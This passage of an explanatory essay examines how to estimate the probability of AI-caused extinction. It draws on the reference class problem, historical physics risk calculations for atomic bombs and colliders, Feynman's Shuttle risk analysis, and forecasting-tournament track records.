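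A p(doom) can change in the same way when we switch from years to centuries. Suppose we know only that AI carries some constant risk of extinction every year. If we treat every risk per century from 0 to 100% as equally likely, our p(doom) for the century is 50%. If we treat every risk per year as equally likely, the chance of surviving 100 years is the average of (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ over all values of r from 0 to 1:

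∫₀¹ (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ dr = 1/101

This is about 1%, so our p(doom) for the century is now 99%. Neither calculation contains any information about AI.

Physicists have met the same difficulty with particles. If two particles can each be in one of two states, the probability that both are in the first state depends on how we count the arrangements. If we count them as we would for two labelled balls in two boxes, there are four, and the probability is 1/4. If swapping the particles makes no difference, there are three, and the probability is 1/3. If the particles can't share a state, the probability is zero. Photons follow the second way of counting and electrons the third. Physicists had to discover this by studying the particles, because they couldn't have worked it out from ignorance alone.

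Defenders of the principle reply that we should use it only where a real symmetry determines how to divide the possibilities. If a prize is behind one of three doors and we know nothing else, each door clearly has a probability of 1/3. Alexander's third coin has such a symmetry, because someone chose the label "heads" arbitrarily and we don't know which group of outcomes it refers to, so swapping the labels wouldn't change what we know. We do know what "extinction" and "survival" refer to, so the coin example doesn't support a 50% probability of doom.

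Little of Alexander's defence depends on the claim. He adds that nobody is in this position, since we all know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. We also know that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. But there is no agreed way to turn these two facts into a number, so people who accept both can reach very different probabilities. For cases of real ignorance, some critics prefer a range of probabilities, perhaps the whole range from 0 to 1, or no probability at all.

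### The reference class problem

Frequentists have a related difficulty. Hájek asks for his own probability of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname. Suppose 60% of men, 75% of non-smokers and 68% of male non-smokers live to 80. None of these percentages is simply his probability, because each describes a different reference class. We could use the narrowest class he belongs to, but with enough details he will be its only member.

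Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every interpretation of probability has some version of this problem, though people often treat it as a problem for frequentists alone. Someone who believes in propensities has to say which features of a situation must stay the same for it to count as the same experiment. Someone who uses the principle of indifference has to say how to divide the possibilities, as with the cubes.

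Subjective Bayesians seem to avoid the reference class problem, because their rules allow any consistent credence and they don't have to choose a class. But Hájek argues that this leaves it unclear why anyone should use such a probability as a guide to life. If they also require credences to match observed frequencies, they have to say which frequencies, and so they must choose a reference class after all.

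Ramsey wanted to explain what makes a degree of belief reasonable as well as consistent. He gave the example of a person who always takes yellow toadstools to be unwholesome. He thought this person's best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome would generally equal the share of yellow toadstools that really are. But a particular yellow toadstool may also be small and growing under an oak, and the share among toadstools of that kind may be quite different.

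Hájek's partial solution is that all probabilities are conditional. In his view, someone has one probability of living to 80 given that he is a man, and another given that he doesn't smoke, but no single probability that ignores all such conditions. This removes the puzzle about which probability is the true one, but we still have to decide which condition to use when we act.

A Bayesian can answer that we don't have to pick one class. Suppose that a comparison with species that met a more capable competitor suggests a 30% risk from AI, and a comparison with earlier technologies suggests 1%. Someone who gives the first comparison a weight of 20% and the second 80% gets 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.8%. Someone who weights them equally gets 15.5%. The two can then argue about the weights, which is more productive than arguing about the final percentages. But the weights are themselves credences,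 so the choice of class has become a choice of weights. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues more generally that calling a probability a credence doesn't solve the problem, and that the real question is which objective considerations should constrain the credence.

The problem is easier for people who make many predictions at once. The paper *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can then minimize it, though they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with 100,000 customers, for example, can group them by age, by smoking or by both, and see which grouping best predicts how many will die. It still won't know the one true probability for any particular customer. Nobody can compare ways of classifying AI by seeing which one best predicts extinctions.

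## How have physicists estimated the risk of catastrophes?

Physicists have sometimes had to ask whether their own experiments could destroy the world. They had no similar disasters to count, so they calculated the risk from theory or used events in nature to set an upper limit on it.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, but only at extremely high temperatures. If the bomb made the air hot enough, the energy from the first fusions might heat nearby air enough to cause more fusion, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

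Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, later head of the laboratory's theoretical division, worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) includes the 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled this.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a detailed calculation in a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946. They asked whether heated air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. If the losses were larger, the air would cool and the reaction would die out. The energy gained per second, for each nitrogen nucleus, is

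gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is their relative speed and Q is the energy from one fusion. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds in the hot gas. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that two nuclei would fuse whenever they touched, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy they expected when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and helium.

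Hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that nearly all of it escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that the energy loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. But the ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. They found this disquieting.

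However, no bomb they could imagine would heat enough air to that temperature. The helium nuclei from the fusions would fly about 57 metres through the air before giving up their energy, so a bomb would have to heat a ball of air at least that far across. They calculated that this would take more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the bomb's energy went into the air, and they expected at most 1% to do so. The bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945, the first atomic explosion, contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

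But they mentioned a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work "highly desirable".

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote the report 13 months after the Trinity test, so nobody could have read that last sentence beforehand. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) nevertheless quotes it as evidence that the people in charge of Trinity went ahead without knowing it was safe. Häggström's broader point has more support from what Teller told his colleague Enrico Fermi in October 1945. Teller said the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts.

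Bethe (1946) made the case for safety publicly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He estimated that a bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million degrees at the centre of an ordinary star. Even if a bomb could heat water to 20 million degrees, he calculated, the most likely reactions would fall short of sustaining themselves by a factor of at least 10²⁶. This margin is so much larger than 1.6 because it applies to a temperature thousands of times lower, at which nuclei rarely get close enough to fuse.

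Bethe also pointed out that stars contain all the common elements of air and water. If any of these reacted easily at such temperatures, it would have burned up long ago or made the stars much brighter. He gave this argument less weight because physicists know the temperature inside a star only from theory.

The historian Alex Wellerstein found that Teller asked for a new calculation in 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb (comment reprinted in Horgan 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*). A group under Gregory Breit started again from first principles and reached essentially the same conclusion.

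By 1975 physicists had also measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had his staff repeat the calculation on modern computers and reported the results in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). They made σ five times larger than the area of the nuclei and assumed a 375-megaton explosion. In the calculation, the reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Batzel concluded that a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea was "completely impossible".

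In 1979 two Livermore physicists calculated that a bomb could ignite the oceans only if the water held about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does. Even then, the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times that of the largest bomb ever tested.

The physicists could improve their estimate because they knew which quantity they were least sure of, and somebody could measure it. In 1946 they used a deliberately pessimistic guess for σ, but thirty years later it had been measured in a laboratory.

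### Three in a million

None of these calculations gives a probability. The best-known figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly* in 1959 (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). She wrote that Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". By her account, calculation had put the chance slightly lower, so the project continued.

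In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in a warning about nuclear explosions. Bethe replied that no such probability had ever existed: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

Bethe was probably right about the calculations. A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio between two flows of energy. Turning it into a probability would require estimating how likely the physicists were to have misjudged the gain or the loss by that much, and nobody seems to have done so. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if a calculated probability had come out just below Compton's limit.

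But Bethe may have been wrong to deny that his colleagues thought in probabilities. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* notes that Compton lived for three years after Buck's account was published and never disputed it. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, Teller said that later work had improved "our assurance of one in a million" to one in many trillions, or no chance at all. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the question by 1991 and played down how much concern there had been in 1945.

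Bethe had once been more cautious. According to Time, he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. In his 1946 article, he acknowledged that some scientists might see a remote chance that the theory was false. "Impossible" and "extremely unlikely" can both be correct if "impossible" describes what follows from the theory and "extremely unlikely" includes the chance that the theory is wrong.

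In 2015, Horgan changed Buck's three in a million to one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The smaller figure appeared again in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) and in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, which drew on the Guardian's article.

Both articles were about Max Tegmark's call for AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. Tegmark said he had made calculations like Compton's and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

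### Could a collider destroy the planet?

In 1999, press reports raised the possibility that a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, would destroy the Earth. The machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. The laboratory's director asked Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and two other physicists to review the danger.

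Physicists considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) could make a black hole or cause empty space to collapse into a different state, but they paid most attention to strangelets. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and had a negative charge, one might attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter.

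Jaffe and his colleagues thought theory alone was enough to rule out dangerous strangelets, but they also looked for evidence from natural collisions. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that have been striking the Moon for billions of years. The Moon is still there, so such collisions can produce dangerous strangelets only very rarely, if at all.

The absence of disasters puts an upper limit on their risk, just as the absence of decays in a detector full of protons puts an upper limit on the rate of proton decay. If the Moon has survived a million times as many comparable collisions as RHIC will ever produce, the upper limit on the total risk from RHIC is about 3 in a million.

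It is hard to decide which natural collisions are comparable to RHIC's. Gold is rare in cosmic rays and on the Moon, so Jaffe and his colleagues had to substitute lighter nuclei such as iron. At RHIC, two nuclei also meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, a strangelet would fly off at great speed and might break up before it could do any harm. In that case, the Moon's survival would be weaker evidence that RHIC is safe.

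The limit therefore depends on what we assume about how strangelets form and whether they survive. AI Impacts reports that it ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, a factor of 500,000. The college graduates' estimates of extinction risk changed by about the same factor when the Forecasting Research Institute altered the format of its question. But readers of the collider review can see which assumption gives each limit and dispute that assumption.

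Three physicists connected with CERN, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, used supernovae instead of the Moon. When two cosmic-ray nuclei collide head-on in space, they could leave a slow strangelet behind. Some of these strangelets would drift into the clouds of gas that form new stars. A dangerous one would convert its star into strange matter, releasing so much energy that astronomers would see something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has only a few supernovae per century, so dangerous strangelets must be rare. From this the physicists derived an upper limit of 2×10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million, for the risk from RHIC.

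This argument avoids the problem of fast strangelets, but it assumes that any strangelet that lived long enough to do damage on Earth would also live long enough to reach a star. Strangelets that decayed on the way wouldn't affect the number of supernovae.

### Kent's 120 deaths

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz described their limit as "safe and stringent". The physicist Adrian Kent objected in 2000 that it was neither, if we consider what is at stake. The world's population was then about six billion, so the expected number of deaths could be as high as

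2×10⁻⁸ × 6×10⁹ = 120

Kent pointed out that nobody would allow RHIC to run if it were certain to kill 120 people, for example through radiation. The weakest limit from the Moon, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths.

He then worked out what limit would match governments' existing radiation rules. The risk of extinction should be below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year if we don't count future generations, and below about 10⁻²² if we do. He also wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on an acceptable limit well before anybody built the machine.

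Jaffe and his colleagues called their limits "a comfortable margin of error" in the first version of their review. They removed the phrase from the final version and said instead that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

The 120 deaths are an upper limit on the expected number. Most physicists thought that dangerous strangelets can't exist, in which case the expected number is zero. Kent objects to treating the limit from cosmic rays or supernovae as reassuring by itself. Anyone who wants to show that the risk is below 10⁻¹⁵ also has to rely on theory, and so has to decide how far to trust it.

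The Earth's survival since RHIC began operating in 2000 is almost no help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe, because we would have expected to survive whether that risk was zero or 1 in 100,000.

Jaffe and his colleagues put the risk of a collapse of empty space below 2×10⁻³⁶, because cosmic rays have collided so many times in the part of the universe that could have affected us. AI Impacts is sceptical of this figure because it relies on our own survival. If such a collapse had happened here, nobody would be around to notice, so observers always find that their own region has survived. Supernovae in other galaxies are better evidence, because we can watch a distant star explode without being killed by it.

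In 2005 Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a way to avoid this difficulty. If natural catastrophes often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before destruction reached them. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that such catastrophes probably strike any given place less than once in a billion years. This limit applies to colliders only if the same kinds of collision have already happened in nature.

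### What if the safety argument is wrong?

In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about a plan to explode an atomic bomb underwater. Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures, admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics, and he had found no mistake in anyone's calculation. He worried about mistakes that nobody could foresee, because even the best human intellect "has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" in new territory.

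Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg expressed this worry as a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A physicist's calculation gives only P(X | A), the risk of a catastrophe X if the argument A is sound. We want the overall risk, P(X), which also depends on how likely the argument is to contain a serious flaw and how large the risk would be if it did.

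Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, and if it does, we would put the risk at one in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk, and 99.9% of it comes from the second term. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

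| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

Making the calculated risk a million times smaller hardly affects the total. The other two numbers affect it a great deal, but they are judgements. Ord and his colleagues used the rate at which journals retract scientific papers as a rough guide to the chance of a flaw. This makes published papers the reference class, but we could argue that physicists check a calculation about the end of the world more carefully than an average paper, or that such calculations are harder to get right.

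Nuclear physicists have made serious mistakes of this kind, including some at the laboratory whose scientists had been right about nitrogen. In 1954 that laboratory's designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel, would contribute almost nothing. It reacted strongly, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons and spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands.

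A flaw in the argument doesn't make the catastrophe likely. If someone had found an error in the nitrogen calculation in 1946, Bethe could still have cited the stars as evidence, and the risk would have remained small. This is a good reason to look for several arguments. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe is one in 1,000 when both fail, the chance that both fail and the catastrophe happens is one in a billion. But two arguments that share an assumption can fail together, so the second adds much less.

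Sometimes scientists cannot calculate the risk. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine the DNA of different organisms, and some feared that they might create a deadly new germ. They had no theory from which to calculate the probability of this, so they could not fill in the first term of the formula. They stopped certain experiments in 1974, met at Asilomar in California the following year, and agreed on strict guidelines, which they relaxed as evidence of safety built up. Paul Berg, who led the effort, said in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks but had no data at the time.

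The same formula makes very low estimates of p(doom) hard to defend. Suppose someone has an argument that AI is harmless, but accepts a one in ten chance that the argument is wrong, and would put the risk at 5% if it is. Their p(doom) should be at least 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, which is 50 times the upper end of Yann LeCun's estimate, 0.01%. To stay below 0.01%, they would have to be far more certain of their argument, or think the risk is small even if the argument is wrong.

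Very high estimates can also be wrong because the argument behind them is mistaken. If someone's argument implies a 95% chance of doom, but they think it has a 20% chance of being wrong and would say 10% without it, they should report 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 78%. The chance of a mistake pulls both very high and very low estimates towards what the person would believe without the argument, though people can still disagree about what that is.

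### Feynman and the Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, who had worked under Bethe at Los Alamos, served on the commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, he examined how NASA had estimated the risk.

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lowest. He remarked that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

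The managers' figure had little support. NASA argued in one document that the probability of success for a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The launch range's safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Many of those failures were on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. He thought NASA might get the risk below 1 in 100 by taking special care in choosing and inspecting parts, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. He was using judgement too, but he started from a reference class and could say why the Shuttle might do better than average.

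The Shuttle's flight record also tests the two estimates. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight, after 24 successes. A run of 24 successes has a probability of 0.99²⁴, or 79%, if the risk per flight is the engineers' 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it is the managers' 1 in 100,000. The successes therefore favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to one, while the loss favoured the engineers' by 1,000 to one.

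That comparison is a little unfair to the managers, because Feynman interviewed the engineers after the accident, and hindsight may have raised their estimates. Later flights are a better test. NASA redesigned the boosters and flew the Shuttle another 110 times, losing *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of at least one loss in 110 flights is 67% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about 0.1% if it is 1 in 100,000.

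Before NASA lost a Shuttle, engineers had found that hot gas was eroding the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case the gas had burned a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode, so any erosion was a sign that they didn't understand the joint. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had also calculated a safety factor, but they got theirs by deliberately exaggerating the danger before anything had gone wrong.

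## Can a forecaster's track record replace an error bar?

A laboratory can rely on an instrument that nobody there understands, as long as it has given correct readings on known samples. We could treat forecasters the same way. Someone who can't produce a formula for their p(doom) may still have a record of accurate forecasts, and we might use the size of their past errors to estimate how far off the new figure could be.

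If we have checked a thermometer only between 0 and 100 °C, we don't know how accurate it will be in a furnace. Forecasters have built their records mainly on questions about events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely, with answers known within a year or two.

### How to score a forecast

When calibrated forecasters call events 20% likely, about 20% of those events happen, but calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but can't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A second forecaster, also calibrated, says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, which shows people which days are likely to be wet.

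A scoring rule grades both qualities with one number. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give the two best-known rules for a yes-or-no question as

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

logarithmic score = ln f

where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The logarithmic (log) score is also 0 for a perfect forecast, but has no lower limit. The first rain forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.42 and the second 0.18, so the second wins.

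| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0002 | −0.01 |
| 90% | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 1.62 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 1.96 | −4.61 |
| 1 in a million | 2.00 | −13.8 |
| 0 | 2.00 | −∞ |

Both rules are proper, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who is 70% confident of rain expects a Brier score of 0.42 if they say 70%, 0.50 if they say 90% and 0.60 if they say 100%. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were 1 − f, the same person would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%, so they would do best by pretending to be certain.

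The Brier and log rules differ most on rare events. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same but their log scores are far apart. This is why Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend log scores for questions about existential risk. Under the log rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament risked this penalty by ruling out AI extinction, though nobody could score their forecasts if it happened.

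We can compare two forecasters' scores fairly only if they answered the same questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that forecasters can improve their average by choosing easy questions. The second rain forecaster would worsen their 0.18 average by forecasting coin tosses, because even the best possible forecast of a fair coin scores 0.50.

### What the superforecasters achieved

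Most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from tournaments sponsored in the early 2010s by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Philip Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited and trained volunteers, selected the most accurate and combined their forecasts. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the team's average Brier scores over four years and more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. The competitors included other research teams and a prediction market in which intelligence analysts could use classified information.

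*Research summary prediction polling* reports that the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts on 200 questions. Forecasters could keep revising their answers until a question closed, so some of those forecasts were probably made in the last days, when the answer was nearly clear. Still, the project beat people who could also revise their answers.

The organisers wanted questions on which skill could make a difference, so they chose events that the question writers thought were between 10% and 90% likely. For example, they asked whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013 and how many people would die in naval clashes in the South China Sea. They left out questions such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day, because virtually everyone would get them right.

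Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, and several colleagues called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". They objected that tournaments are the wrong way to estimate the risk of extreme events. Tetlock and colleagues reply that this was never the programme's aim. They compare the criticism to dismissing a 30% improvement in people's eyesight because nobody can yet see a predator miles away.

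But they concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, which matters for p(doom). They also say that nobody had tested whether superforecasters could cope with extreme risks. Neither they nor Taleb knows how rare an event has to be before the benefit disappears. They argue that Taleb needs probabilities himself, because anyone guarding against catastrophes has to decide which ones are plausible enough to prepare for.

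### The AI questions that have resolved

The 2022 tournament included short-range questions partly so that researchers could later check whether accurate forecasters also had distinctive views about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability that participants had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

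| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If we multiply the four probabilities in each column, the outcomes favour the experts by about 65 to one. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but all four depended on how quickly the same kind of AI system improved. If we treat the results as one surprise instead of four, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to one.

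The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate only on AI. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

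Neither group, judged by its members' individual forecasts, did better than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. When an event doesn't happen, a person who gave it 5% scores worse than a method that gave it zero, even if 5% was right, so 38 questions are a harsh test. The participants did much better than educated members of the public, and taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about another standard deviation, but even the median wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

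Participants who were more accurate on these questions didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the record gives us almost no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%. A weak relationship could still exist, because 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly, and few of them were about AI.

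Records from other competitions may support higher estimates. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament noticed that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which have done unusually well in open forecasting contests, give a higher probability of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter warned that this is a tiny sample of people who influence each other.

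Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since 2022. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is therefore worth nearly seven percentage points. The four best earlier systems had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

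A survey in April and May 2026 had a similar result. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a system can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened, the highest estimate for any system was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

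The institute asked the same experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040. On its ten-point scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved.

These mistakes are a reason to raise a p(doom) that was low because its author expected AI to develop slowly. They matter less to someone who already expected powerful AI this century, as the sceptics in the institute's study of 22 people did, but thought people would keep control of it. Faster progress may leave less time for safety work, but the questions in the table were about what AI can do, not whether people can control it.

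The next large set of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Would we notice if someone exaggerated rare risks?

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't choose between them by comparing their track records. The first may do slightly better on everyday questions but still exaggerate rare dangers by a factor of thousands.

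Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so F is the better forecaster. They ask how many forecasts we would need for a 95% chance that F gets the better score. Their answer is on the order of a hundred million with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score.

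They reason that only one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%, so G makes a mistake on 1% of questions. On those questions, G's expected log score is worse by an amount on the order of 0.01. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Luck changes individual scores far more than that, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so F's advantage becomes visible only after about 1/0.01⁴, or 10⁸, forecasts. With the Brier score, the advantage is smaller, about 0.01³, and the number of forecasts needed rises to about 1/0.01⁶, or 10¹².

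Most of that luck comes from giving F and G different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out what happens if both answer the same ones, but we can do so with their other assumptions. On 99% of the questions F and G now give identical answers, so luck affects both scores equally and cancels out. Only the rare events matter. If a rare event has a true probability p, F's expected advantage in log score is

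p × ln(p / 0.01) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.99)

This averages about 0.0025 for values of p between 0 and 1%. The variance of the advantage also comes to about 0.0025. For a 95% chance that F is ahead after n rare events, the average advantage has to be 1.645 times its own standard deviation, which is √(0.0025/n). Solving for n gives

n = 1.645² × 0.0025 / 0.0025² ≈ 1,100

So F needs roughly 1,000 rare events, or about 100,000 questions, instead of a hundred million. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 800 rare events, or 80,000 questions, instead of a trillion. These figures are rough, because only about five of the 1,000 rare events will happen and the bell curve is not very accurate for such small numbers. We can also skip the other 99,000 questions, since F and G agree on them.

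G's mistake in this example is quite small. The true probabilities of the rare events average 0.5%, so G's 1% is too high by a factor of two overall. Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about a much bigger exaggeration, in which someone says 1% when the truth is one in a million, and that is easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If 1% was right, the chance of this was

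0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If the true probability was one in a million, the chance of this result was 99.97%. The result favours the lower figure by about 20 to one. Physicists use the same reasoning to set an upper limit on the rate of proton decay after seeing no decays. Narayanan and Kapoor call the overestimation of tail risks "empirically undetectable", which is too strong for a mistake this large.

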